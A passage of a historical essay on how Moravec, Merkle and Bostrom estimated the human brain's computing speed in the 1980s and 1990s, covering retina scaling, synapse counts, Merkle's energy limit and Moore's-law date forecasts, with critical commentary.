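# Brain compute estimates in 1980s and 1990s nanotechnology and transhumanist writing

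## What it means to give the brain a computing speed

Brain compute estimates express the work of the human brain in operations per second, a measure engineers use to compare computers. People make them to compare brains with machines, and usually to guess when the machines will catch up. Between 1988 and 1999, a small circle of writers interested in nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and transhumanism (the view that people should be free to extend their capacities with technology) produced several such estimates. The names that recur are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics.

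Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) put the brain's "raw" power between 10^13 (a one followed by thirteen zeros) and 10^16 operations per second. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated the equivalent of 10^14. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) took Moravec's figure as the bottom of a range and put the top at 10^17. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude, so the highest of these figures is ten thousand times the lowest.

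Moravec and Bostrom nevertheless drew dates from these loose estimates. Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. Bostrom thought that the hardware for human-level machine intelligence would probably exist by 2025 and might arrive as early as 2004. They could do this partly because the estimates counted different things, and partly because, when computing power grows exponentially, even a large difference in the estimate changes the date by relatively few years.

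### Neurons and spikes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and Moravec and Bostrom both put their number in the human brain at about 100 billion. The inside of a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside. When the neuron receives enough input from other neurons, sodium ions rush in and the voltage briefly rises above zero. This pulse, called a spike or nerve impulse, travels along the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's output. A branch of the axon meets another neuron at a synapse, where the first cell passes its signal to the second. Moravec put the number of synapses in the brain at 100 trillion (10^14), and Merkle put it at ten times that.

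A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second. Neurons can fire much faster than they usually do. Moravec credited a single neuron with up to 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, while Merkle used an average of 10 and Bostrom an average of 100.

It is not obvious what should count as one step of computation in the brain. A chip's designer decides what an instruction is, and the chip's clock marks off the steps, but nobody defined such steps for the brain. Spikes are all-or-nothing, like digital signals, but whether the receiving neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, as Bostrom acknowledged in a note to his estimate. Counting only the signals that arrive at synapses leaves out this timing, and there is no clear place to stop when trying to count everything that might matter.

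### Operations, MIPS and FLOP/s

"Operations per second", or ops, is the loosest unit, since an operation can be any basic step. Moravec preferred MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is something like adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. His 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. Later writers have mostly used FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on decimal numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, chose it for its study of the brain's computing power.

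Two estimates of the brain's speed in "operations per second" may count very different things. Merkle wrote that people ask how many mips or megaflops an IBM PC or a Cray supercomputer can do, but that neither measure quite fits a brain. He proposed counting synapse operations, meaning signals handled at synapses, or the total distance that all the brain's nerve impulses travel in a second. For the retina, he counted additions of continuously varying quantities. Moravec counted the instructions of an ordinary computer. Bostrom's upper figure counts the bits that signals carry across synapses, and he labelled both these bits and Moravec's instructions "ops".

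With that caution, the table lists the speeds of some machines of the period, taken from Moravec and Bostrom, to give a sense of scale. It counts one instruction as one operation, as Bostrom did.

| Machine or estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Apple Macintosh, 1984 | 5 × 10^5 (half a MIPS) |
| Personal computer costing $1,000, 1990 | 10^6 (1 MIPS) |
| Personal computer, 1997 | over 10^8 (100 MIPS) |
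| Fastest supercomputer, December 1997 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| Human brain, bottom of Merkle's range | 10^13 |
| Human brain, Moravec in 1998 | 10^14 |
| Human brain, top of Bostrom's range | 10^17 |

A desktop computer of 1997 had about a millionth of the power that Moravec estimated for the brain, and about a billionth of Bostrom's highest estimate. How close the best supercomputer came depended on the estimate. Merkle's lowest was seven times the machine's speed, and Bostrom's highest was nearly 70,000 times its speed.

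### What "match" can mean

Whether a computer matches the brain depends on what the computer has to do. One possible task is to simulate the brain's parts. A programmer would model every neuron and synapse, connect the models as they are connected in the brain, and run them at the brain's speed. Writers in the 1990s called this uploading when the software copied a particular person's brain, and the later term is whole brain emulation. Merkle wrote in his Xerox technical report *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) that a complete analysis of the human brain's cell connections was "only a few decades away". The computing speed required depends on how much detail each model neuron includes. Bostrom observed that a neuroscientist who wants to follow a cell's chemistry could use any amount of computer time. He expected that most of this detail could be left out, and his 10^17 figure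 is for simplified, standardised neurons.

A machine might instead reproduce what the brain does without copying how the brain does it. Moravec took this approach when he rated animals and people by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. His 100 million MIPS, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs, each doing the job of about a thousand neurons without tracking them individually. Nobody had such programs for most of the brain, so an estimate of this kind is partly a guess about how good the software will be.

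The brain's speed rating also depends on whether a computer is imitating the brain or a person is imitating a computer. Moravec remarked that a person working as a general-purpose calculator manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. That is at least 10^14 times slower than his own figure for the brain, but both ratings are correct because they measure different things.

Merkle's range concerned raw switching capacity. This approach counts elementary events in the brain, such as signals arriving at synapses, and compares them with the number of times a computer's logic gates can switch. It counts every event, useful or not, which is a weakness if much of the brain's activity is redundant. Bostrom thought it was, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. A thousand cells carrying the same message add a thousand times as much to the count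 as one cell would.

Thomas Donaldson read Merkle's paper on a mailing list about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and asked why such a number mattered. As Merkle (1989) summarised it in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, Donaldson's objection was that general measures of speed mean little, because a computer designed for one problem will beat a similarly complex computer designed for another at that problem. Merkle agreed but thought this was largely beside the point. He argued that for any task people already perform, the brain proves that some arrangement of that much machinery can do it, and that a device with a million times the capacity, built specifically for the same task, would do it a million times faster. This is a good argument about what is possible, but it doesn't help an engineer find the right arrangement, and anyone who wants to date the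 arrival of thinking machines has to say when somebody will find it.

The authors reached their numbers by three methods:

- The synapse-count method multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, and sometimes by the operations or bits per signal. It gave Merkle his 10^16 and Bostrom his 10^17.
- The retina-scaling method, which Moravec used, starts from the computing power that reproduces the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and multiplies it by how much larger the brain is.
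- The energy-limit method, the subject of Merkle's 1989 article, divides the brain's power supply by the energy cost of one basic nerve event to get a maximum number of events per second.

Scaling up from the retina gives an estimate of the computing speed needed to reproduce the brain's behaviour. Counting synapses or dividing up the brain's energy use instead gives a number of physical events, which Bostrom then took as the computing speed needed to simulate the brain neuron by neuron.

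### Where the estimates appeared

None of these three papers appeared in a neuroscience journal. Merkle's appeared in August 1989 in *Foresight Update*, the newsletter of the Foresight Institute. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) recounts that K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he expected assemblers to build, among other things, nanocomputers, which would be microscopic mechanical computers of great power.

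The Foresight Institute's newsletter *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) opened with a plan to freeze tissue from endangered species so that future technology could restore the species, and it listed the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky among the institute's advisers. It also carried Merkle's article *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), in which he asked how many megabytes a brain holds, as one would ask of a PC. Ten months later, in his article on speed, he asked how fast the brain computes.

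Much of the discussion took place online, including in sci.nanotech, a group on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups older than the web. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall founded and moderated the group. Merkle posted his energy article there on 16 June 1989, before the newsletter printed it, and Hall copied in the exchange with Donaldson from the cryonics list. In 1992 Rob Jellinghaus, a participant who worked at the software company Autodesk, described the group as a place for informal discussion and referred people who wanted practical ideas to the journals.

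The Extropians mailing list, which grew up around the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, played a similar part in the 1990s. Max More and Tom Morrow had launched the magazine in 1988. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* dates the list to 1991 and reports thousands of subscribers to it and its offshoots. Bostrom, who took part, later wrote that the quality of postings on transhumanist lists varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best were well ahead of anything in print.

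The *Journal of Transhumanism*, now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, was intended to be more academic. Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in early 1998, according to the journal's *A Short History of the Journal*. The first issue, in March 1998, contained one paper, by Moravec. Bostrom sent the abstract to the Extropians list on 23 March under the heading *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*. By October the journal had published two articles, and Hanson (1998), its new chief editor, wrote to the list in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism* to find experts willing to review more.

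### Why they wanted a number

Nanotechnologists used the brain as a measure of computing power because they expected molecular-scale components to make computers too powerful for ordinary comparisons to mean anything. At the first Foresight conference, in October 1989, Bill Joy of the computer company Sun Microsystems asked what people could do with a trillion processors and admitted that he had trouble envisioning it, according to Foresight Institute's *1989: The Conference That Started a Field*. Merkle supposed that a mature nanotechnology would deliver a desktop computer capable of 10^25 gate operations per second, and wrote that with the right software it would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion human beings. Dividing 10^25 by the two ends of his range for the brain gives those figures. This somewhat overstates the computer's power, since a gate operation is a single action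 of the simplest logic element and one addition takes dozens of them, but the difference hardly matters when the ratio is at least a billion.

In his reply to Donaldson, Merkle dismissed the fear that such machines would turn on their masters. He worried more that they would do roughly what their builders designed them to do, and that the person setting the tasks might not be someone "we like very much". He wrote the paper because people could consider this beforehand only if they knew the hardware was possible.

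Moravec and Bostrom both tried to predict when human-equivalent hardware would arrive, meaning a computer whose speed equals an estimate of the brain's, whether or not anyone has the software to use it. All three authors accepted that software was a separate problem and expected somebody to solve it.

### Moore's law, and how a speed becomes a date

Turning a speed into a date requires a forecast of how quickly computers will improve, and these writers based theirs on the historical trend known as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom admitted that it was no longer clear exactly what the law was. He stated it as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, added that the latest data suggested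 twelve, and recommended redefining it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moravec had plotted nearly the same measure, the MIPS that $1,000 would buy. By his account, capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months by the late 1990s.

If today's machine runs at speed C, the brain runs at speed B, and computers double in speed every T years, then computers will match the brain in T × log2(B/C) years, where log2(B/C) is the number of doublings needed. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so an author who underestimates the brain's speed tenfold predicts the date a little over three years too early if T is one year, and five years too early if T is eighteen months. Bostrom made this point in defence of his upper estimate. Even the full ten-thousandfold disagreement amounts to only about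 thirteen doublings, or thirteen to twenty years, which is why the authors could be so relaxed about it.

Other choices moved the date just as far. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 was some 15,000 times as fast as a personal computer, a gap of nearly fourteen doublings, so the date depended heavily on which of the two had to match the brain. Bostrom's dates were for the best supercomputers. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so his date was for when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. The date also depended on the doubling time. Going from 100 MIPS in 1997 to Moravec's 100 million MIPS takes about twenty doublings, which means 2017 at twelve months each, 2027 at eighteen months and 2037 at two years.

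All of this assumes that the doubling continues. Moravec was confident that it would, recalling that experienced engineers had announced the end of progress in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips approached three micrometres, and that the industry had then sped up. Bostrom was more cautious and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. For anything later, he argued, forecasters have to ask directly what is physically feasible and accept that the answer will not include a date. Drexler and his colleagues had been working on that kind of question since the 1980s.

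## Moravec's retina estimate of 1988

Moravec began comparing brains with computers in the early 1970s, as a student at Stanford University. He was working on stereo vision, in which a program judges distances by comparing two views of a scene. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even this in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. He first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with the switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second, compared with about 10^6 for the computers available to AI researchers.

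A millionfold shortfall in computing power was unwelcome news in the field. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence. He thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would require two Newtons and three Einsteins.

### The visual system against a PDP-10

Moravec set out the comparison in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye's signal to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. Neurons in and near the retina apply simple operations to this picture, such as picking out edges or movement. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, computes as intensively as the retina, with each layer extracting something more abstract than the one before. The cortex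 is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he estimated that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations per second, each covering a million pixels.

He then timed a PDP-10 on one such operation, which makes edges stand out by subtracting from each pixel the average brightness of its surroundings. In tightly written code, the computer took at least 10 seconds to process a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about sixteen times as large and would take 160 seconds. The visual system does 10,000 of these operations in one second, so the computer was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

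Moravec cut this from 1.6 million PDP-10s to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer can skip uninteresting parts of a picture. He allowed "an order of magnitude" for that, although the reduction is a factor of sixteen. He also admitted that the answer depends on the programming. The same operations written in interpreted Lisp, which is easier to program in but slower to run, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines. Engineers would need far fewer if they took the PDP-10s apart and rewired the components for this one task.

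Moravec also reached a factor of about a million by a second method, which measures a machine's power by how unpredictably it can change state. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out any of 32 instructions, using any of 16 registers and any of about 262,000 memory locations. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, so the machine's power is at most 27 million bits per second. A chart in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES* (1977), where he reworked the material, places the PDP-10 at about 10^7 bits per second and a human being between 10^13 and 10^14.

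Moravec blamed this gap for much of the slow progress in AI. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1976 essay he revised in 1978, he complained that researchers were devoting their effort to finding efficient methods that might not exist. He compared them to people trying to design an aeroplane without a good engine, and remarked that with enough power a shingle will fly. The largest scientific computers of the day were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10, but he estimated that even they were a thousand times too slow for human vision. He thought electronics could close the whole gap in ten years.

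### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy answered the first essay within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), writing that he generally doubted its conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level vision even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase, so their views were closer than Moravec's later recollection suggests.

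McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own numbers. If seeing a picture takes a thousand operations and each takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 should be able to fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that the newer KL-10 would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, somebody should have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision, very slowly, on an existing machine. Nobody had done so, which suggests that nobody knew which thousand operations to run.

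Moravec partly answers this in his essay. He expected researchers to find good methods by trying many rival schemes and comparing the results, and they can't do much of that if every trial takes two days. On this argument, researchers need speed to discover the right program. He also made a stronger claim, that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false".

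### From the retina to a billion operations

By the mid-1980s Moravec had decided to present his thinking "more rigorously and more dispassionately" in a book, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988 as *Mind Children*. For the book he redid his estimate of the brain's computing power, starting from the retina alone.

The retina is part of the brain, but its position makes it easy to study, even in living animals, and neuroscientists understood its function better than that of almost any other neural tissue. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) described how it works. It has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. The light-sensitive cells pass their signals to narrow bipolar cells and to horizontal cells, which spread more widely. Amacrine cells interconnect the bipolar cells, and ganglion cells collect the results and send them down the optic nerve.

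The horizontal cells spread widely, so they respond to the general brightness of an area, while a bipolar cell responds mainly to a small patch within it. Subtracting one signal from the other gives the difference between the patch and its surroundings. A ganglion cell's output therefore indicates a change in brightness, either across space, which usually means an edge, or over time, which usually means that something has moved. A plain, evenly lit wall produces little signal.

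Programs for robot vision did much the same work as the retina. To find edges, a program compares each point in a digitised picture with its neighbours. If it compares a point with the average of a five-by-five block, it fetches 25 brightness values, adds them up, divides and subtracts. This takes about fifty instructions, not counting the decision about whether there is an edge. Moravec estimated that one complete edge or motion detection took about 100 instructions. He used this figure to convert the work of nerve tissue into computer instructions, because the retina and the program start from similar images and produce similar results.

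The rest is multiplication. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries one detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec gave this breakdown in 1998, but he had already arrived at 10^9 for the retina in the 1980s, and the figures behind it were older still. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so the 10 seconds it took to process a 256-by-256 picture in 1976 come to about 150 instructions per point. Applying that one operation to ten one-million-pixel pictures a second would take 1.5 billion instructions per second, nearly the same as the later figure for the whole retina. Moravec's estimates thus kept nearly the same starting point for more than twenty years, while the number he multiplied it by changed.

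### From the retina to the brain

Moravec multiplied his retina estimate by 10,000 to get 10^13 operations per second for the brain. In 2004 he recalled that he had extrapolated "by neuron count", but the neuron counts he normally used give a factor of only 1,000. He credited the brain with 100 billion neurons, both in the 1970s and in 1998, and the retina with 100 million. A factor of 1,000 would have given 10^12 operations per second for the brain, the same as his rough figure from the early 1970s.

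At least two things could explain the extra factor of ten. Moravec may have used a higher neuron count for the brain, since estimates in the 1980s ran as high as 10^12, and dividing that by the retina's 10^8 gives 10,000. Or he may have compromised between neuron count and volume. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and by his 1998 figures the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. The factor of 10,000 is exactly halfway between those ratios in orders of magnitude. The compromise fits his other numbers better, since he would not have had to change his usual neuron count for one book, but he did not mention it when he looked back at the estimate.

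McCarthy's *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, apparently written in 1986, is based on the manuscript and asks for full references so that readers can trace Moravec's sources.

Moravec's estimate works out to ten instructions per second for each of the retina's 100 million neurons, given a total of a billion, and a hundred for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, given a total of ten trillion. Accepting both the estimate and his usual count of 100 billion therefore means assuming that an average brain neuron does ten times as much useful work as a retinal one. That may well be true, since bigger cells have room for more connections, but it is the kind of guess about neurons that the method is supposed to avoid.

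### What the method avoids and what it assumes

Scaling up from the retina is attractive because it needs no theory of the neuron. Moravec could accept that neurons are more complicated than a count of synapses and spikes suggests. A program that turns the same images into the same detections as the retina does has matched everything the retina's cells contributed to the result, including any undiscovered chemistry. The method also measures brains in the same unit as computers, so nobody has to decide how many instructions are equivalent to a spike.

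The estimate holds only if the program matches the retina. Moravec counted edge and motion detections, and if the retina does more, his figure of a billion is too low. Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), calls this approach the "functional method" and gives it less weight than estimates that model the brain's mechanisms. His main reasons in the retina's case are that it is uncertain how much computation it takes to reproduce such functions fully, and that the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

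That second doubt is more serious, because the retina is a very small sample. By Moravec's own figures, it contains a thousandth of the brain's neurons and a far smaller share of its volume. His extrapolation rested on an assumption he stated in *Ripples and Puddles*: most of the brain remains mysterious, but all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. He had defended this assumption in the 1970s by citing cases where biologists had traced the wiring of a nervous system, such as parts of the sea slug's brain and the locust's flight controller, and had found efficient and clever arrangements of neurons. He argued that this was to be expected because nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that carried idle neurons would be at a disadvantage.

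This is a reasonable argument against large amounts of waste, but efficient tissues can still do very different amounts of computation. A neuron may be useful because it stores a memory that the animal needs once a year, or because it repeats a message to get it through despite noise. The retina also doesn't have to learn new skills the way the rest of the brain does. Carlsmith notes that learning is one of the brain's abilities, so any estimate for the whole brain has to include the computation learning requires.

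Two participants on the Extropians list argued over the same leap in March 1997. Eugene Leitl called it a "grand sweeping extrapolation" from the retina to the cortex. He objected that it considered only the most trivial functions and assumed, without evidence, that the architecture was the same everywhere. John K. Clark (1997), in *NEURO*, replied that the retina was not trivial, because its neurons are packed a hundred times more densely than anywhere else in the brain. He added that Moravec had sensibly chosen the part that scientists had studied most. Leitl answered that such a density, if true, only showed how special the retina is, and that extrapolations from it hold only for the retina.

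Leitl was right that Clark's fact helps the critics. The difference in density makes the choice of multiplier important, because scaling by volume, as Moravec did in 1998 to reach 10^14, gives an answer a hundred times higher than scaling by neurons. The retina is still some evidence about the rest of the brain, since it is also made of neurons and gives theorists at least one measured point where they would otherwise have none. But nobody can tell from a single point how much brain tissues vary.

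Moravec's choice of the retina may also involve a selection effect. He used it because it was well understood, and scientists may understand it well because it is simple. Carlsmith raises this problem about successful models of neural circuits in general. The success of simple models for some circuits is poor evidence about the rest if the rest have resisted modelling because they are more complicated. He also suggests that researchers may have done better with the senses and the control of movement because the inputs and outputs are easier to identify and measure, not because the neurons do less. This second explanation fits the retina quite well, since an experimenter can choose the image and record from the optic nerve, but it doesn't rule out the first.

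The estimate of 10^13 could be too low if neurons deep in the brain combine thousands of signals in ways that retinal cells do not. It could also be too high if much of the brain's activity is redundant, as Bostrom thought, since an efficient program could leave a good deal of it out.

### The price of ten trillion operations

Moravec turned the estimate into dates by plotting the fall in the cost of computing over the century and extending the line. The forecast in *Mind Children* is conditional: "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would before 2010 provide the ten teraops (10^13 operations per second) needed for a humanlike computer, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Readers have since disagreed about how much he was predicting beyond the hardware.

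The two dates are consistent. Moravec described the trend elsewhere as a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, which is a doubling every two years. The supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as the personal computer, so it should arrive about thirteen doublings, or some 27 years, before 2030, in about 2003. In 2004 Moravec remembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. This differs from what he had written but is compatible with it, because at the same rate a $10,000 machine would arrive between six and seven years before a $1,000 one, in about 2023.

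Moravec's earlier forecasts had sounded far more optimistic. When he first wrote up his ideas in 1974, he proposed connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers to get 10^12 operations per second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build this in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo programme for AI. He hoped that an effort like the one that went into the weapons laboratories might produce the necessary supercomputer in about 20 years, but by the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely.

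Most of the apparent delay in Moravec's forecast comes from assuming a smaller budget. If a $3 billion machine reaches a given speed in 1984 and prices halve every two years, a $1,000 machine reaches it 43 years later, in 2027. Raising the requirement from 10^12 to 10^13 adds only six or seven years. Moravec's view of when computing power would be cheap hardly changed between 1974 and 1988, but he stopped expecting anyone to pay for it while it was still expensive.

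McCarthy doubted some of the technology that was supposed to keep prices falling. In his review of the manuscript, he wrote that many of the ideas for building nanocomputers in the first part of the book involved wishful thinking, and that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge this. Moravec was extending a trend that had already continued through several changes of technology, so his forecast did not depend on nanocomputers in particular. It did require engineers to find some technology that would continue the trend for another four decades.

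Moravec kept the same figures in the early 1990s. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium, and in a 1991 version of it, he wrote that matching the retina would take a billion computations per second, the power of a Cray-2 supercomputer. Emulating the whole brain would take ten thousand times that power. He stressed that the figure applies to things nervous systems do extremely well, such as seeing and moving about, and gave arithmetic as an example of something they do badly. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and went wrong after the 527th, whereas a computer produced more than a billion digits in 1989. Moravec reckoned that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

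## Merkle's synapse count and energy limit of 1989

Moravec based his whole estimate on the retina. Merkle, who cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for his comments, used the retina only as a check on two other calculations, a synapse count and an energy limit. The energy limit was new and gave the article its title.

### Counting synapse operations

The synapse count takes one line. Citing a standard textbook, Kandel and Schwartz's *Principles of Neural Science*, Merkle assumed about 10 impulses per second at each of roughly 10^15 synapses:

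10^15 synapses × 10 impulses per second = 10^16 synapse operations per second

Each arriving impulse makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire. Merkle did not say how many computer instructions it would take to imitate this effect.

The result depends heavily on the number of synapses, which nobody knew well. Merkle's 1988 article on memory had reported estimates from 10^13 to 10^15, and his article on speed uses the top of that range. Using the bottom would have given 10^14 operations per second, a hundred times less.

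### Checking against the retina

For the retina, Merkle started, like Moravec, from the ganglion cells and their comparison of a patch with its surroundings. He assumed that one comparison takes about 100 analog additions, which are sums of continuously varying quantities such as voltages. He also assumed, on the word of the computer-vision researcher Tom Binford, that each cell makes the comparison 100 times per second:

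100 additions × 100 times per second × 1,000,000 fibres = 10^10 analog additions per second

Merkle's textbook gave the retina 10^8 nerve cells and the brain between 10^10 and 10^12. By cell count, the brain is therefore 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which puts its speed between 10^12 and 10^14 additions per second. Merkle said this agreed well with Moravec's estimate.

| | Moravec | Merkle |
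|---|---|---|
| Steps per comparison | 100 instructions | 100 analog additions |
| Comparisons per second | 10 | 100 |
| Fibres in the optic nerve | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| Speed of the retina | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| Multiplier from retina to brain | 10^4 | 10^2 to 10^4 |
| Speed of the brain | 10^13 | 10^12 to 10^14 |

Merkle's and Moravec's figures for the retina differ tenfold, entirely because they assumed different rates at which the retina repeats its work. Their estimates for the brain agree because the middle of Merkle's range of multipliers, 1,000, is a tenth of Moravec's multiplier, which cancels the difference between their retina figures. If Merkle had adopted Moravec's multiplier as well as his method, his estimate for the brain would have been 10^14.

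Neither author defended his repetition rate at any length. Merkle's rate of 100 per second means that each ganglion cell produces a new result every ten milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with his synapse count, in which the average synapse handles only 10 impulses per second, because a fibre firing at that rate could not carry 100 separate results per second. Ganglion cells may well fire faster than the average neuron when the image is changing, so 100 is not absurd, but 10 would have been at least as easy to justify.

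The two figures of 100 steps also represent different amounts of work. In Moravec's edge-finding example, about half of the instructions only fetch brightness values from memory, so a hundred additions involve perhaps twice as much arithmetic as a hundred instructions. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the multiplier, but it loosens the agreement a little further.

### What a nerve impulse costs

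Merkle based his energy limit on one basic event, the movement of an impulse along an axon. He had noticed that as the logic gates on chips became faster and smaller, sending signals between them was becoming a major constraint. Brains face the same constraint because they cannot compute unless impulses carry information between synapses, and every impulse uses a measurable amount of energy.

Merkle put the brain's total power consumption at about 25 watts. He rounded this down to 10 watts, or 10 joules per second, because a significant part of the power does not go to useful computing.

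The energy an impulse uses depends on the kind of axon. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator, with gaps about every millimetre, called nodes of Ranvier, that expose the axon's membrane. An impulse in such an axon jumps from one node to the next, which is faster and uses less energy than travelling along bare membrane. Merkle calculated the energy used in one jump.

A cell membrane is a thin insulating layer with salty, conducting fluid on both sides, so it stores electric charge in the way a capacitor does. The energy stored in a capacitor is half its capacitance multiplied by the square of the voltage. Merkle needed both quantities for one node and the stretch of insulated axon that follows it:

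- **The node.** Membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre. A fairly small node has an area of 30 square micrometres, which gives 3 × 10^-13 farads.
- **The insulated stretch.** This is about 1,000 micrometres long, 500 times the length of the node, but the myelin makes its capacitance about 250 times lower for the same area. It therefore has twice the capacitance of the node, or 6 × 10^-13 farads.
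- **The voltage.** Sodium is more concentrated outside the cell, and this adds the equivalent of another 50 millivolts to the resting cell's 60 in pushing sodium ions inwards. The total is 110 millivolts, or 0.11 volts.

The two capacitances add up to 9 × 10^-13 farads, so the energy is:

½ × 9 × 10^-13 farads × (0.11 volts)^2 ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

A passing impulse discharges this capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it. Dividing the brain's usable power by the cost of a jump gives the limit:

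10 joules per second ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

Merkle called these jumps "Ranvier ops". Each covers a millimetre, so the distances travelled by all the impulses in the brain add up to at most two billion kilometres per second.

### How firm the limit is

Because he was estimating an upper bound, Merkle chose most of his inputs so that any error would make the limit too high. He assumed small nodes and pointed out that thicker axons and axons without myelin use more energy. He also cited work on the heat that nerves give off as evidence of further energy use he had left out. Recharging the capacitor from a fixed voltage also wastes about as much energy as the capacitor stores, so a full cycle uses nearer 10^-14 joules, and the limit falls by half.

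Rounding 25 watts down to 10 has the opposite effect. If the brain could spend all 25 watts on impulses, the limit would be 5 × 10^15 jumps per second, so 2 × 10^15 is a bound only if Merkle guessed the useful share of the power correctly. He thought the result was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, which seems fair for the number of jumps. In the sci.nanotech exchange that Merkle answered, Thomas Donaldson suspected an error of up to a factor of ten and dismissed it as trivia.

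It is less clear that impulses are the right thing to limit, because neurons also process signals without firing. Carlsmith points out that the light-sensitive cells of the retina do not produce impulses and instead release more or less of their chemical messenger as the light changes. Bipolar cells, the next in line, do the same. Much of the processing in Merkle's retina calculation therefore happens before there are any impulses to count. These graded signals also use energy, but dividing the brain's power by the energy an impulse uses in one jump along an axon does not give a limit on their number.

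### From millimetres to synapses

Merkle converted his limit on jumps to a limit on synapse operations, because jumps are hard to compare with anything else. He needed the average distance between synapses, which he said neuroscience textbooks did not normally give, so he estimated it from how quickly people see.

A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A signal takes about one millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It also has to travel about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and somewhat beyond, so it crosses at most about one synapse per millimetre. One jump, which covers about a millimetre, therefore corresponds to about one synapse operation, and the brain can perform at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

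This is the weakest step in the article. It starts by treating a maximum as an estimate. A signal could cross at most 100 synapses in 100 milliseconds, and only if it took no time to travel between them. If it crosses ten synapses between seeing and recognising, the same reasoning gives one synapse per centimetre and a limit ten times lower.

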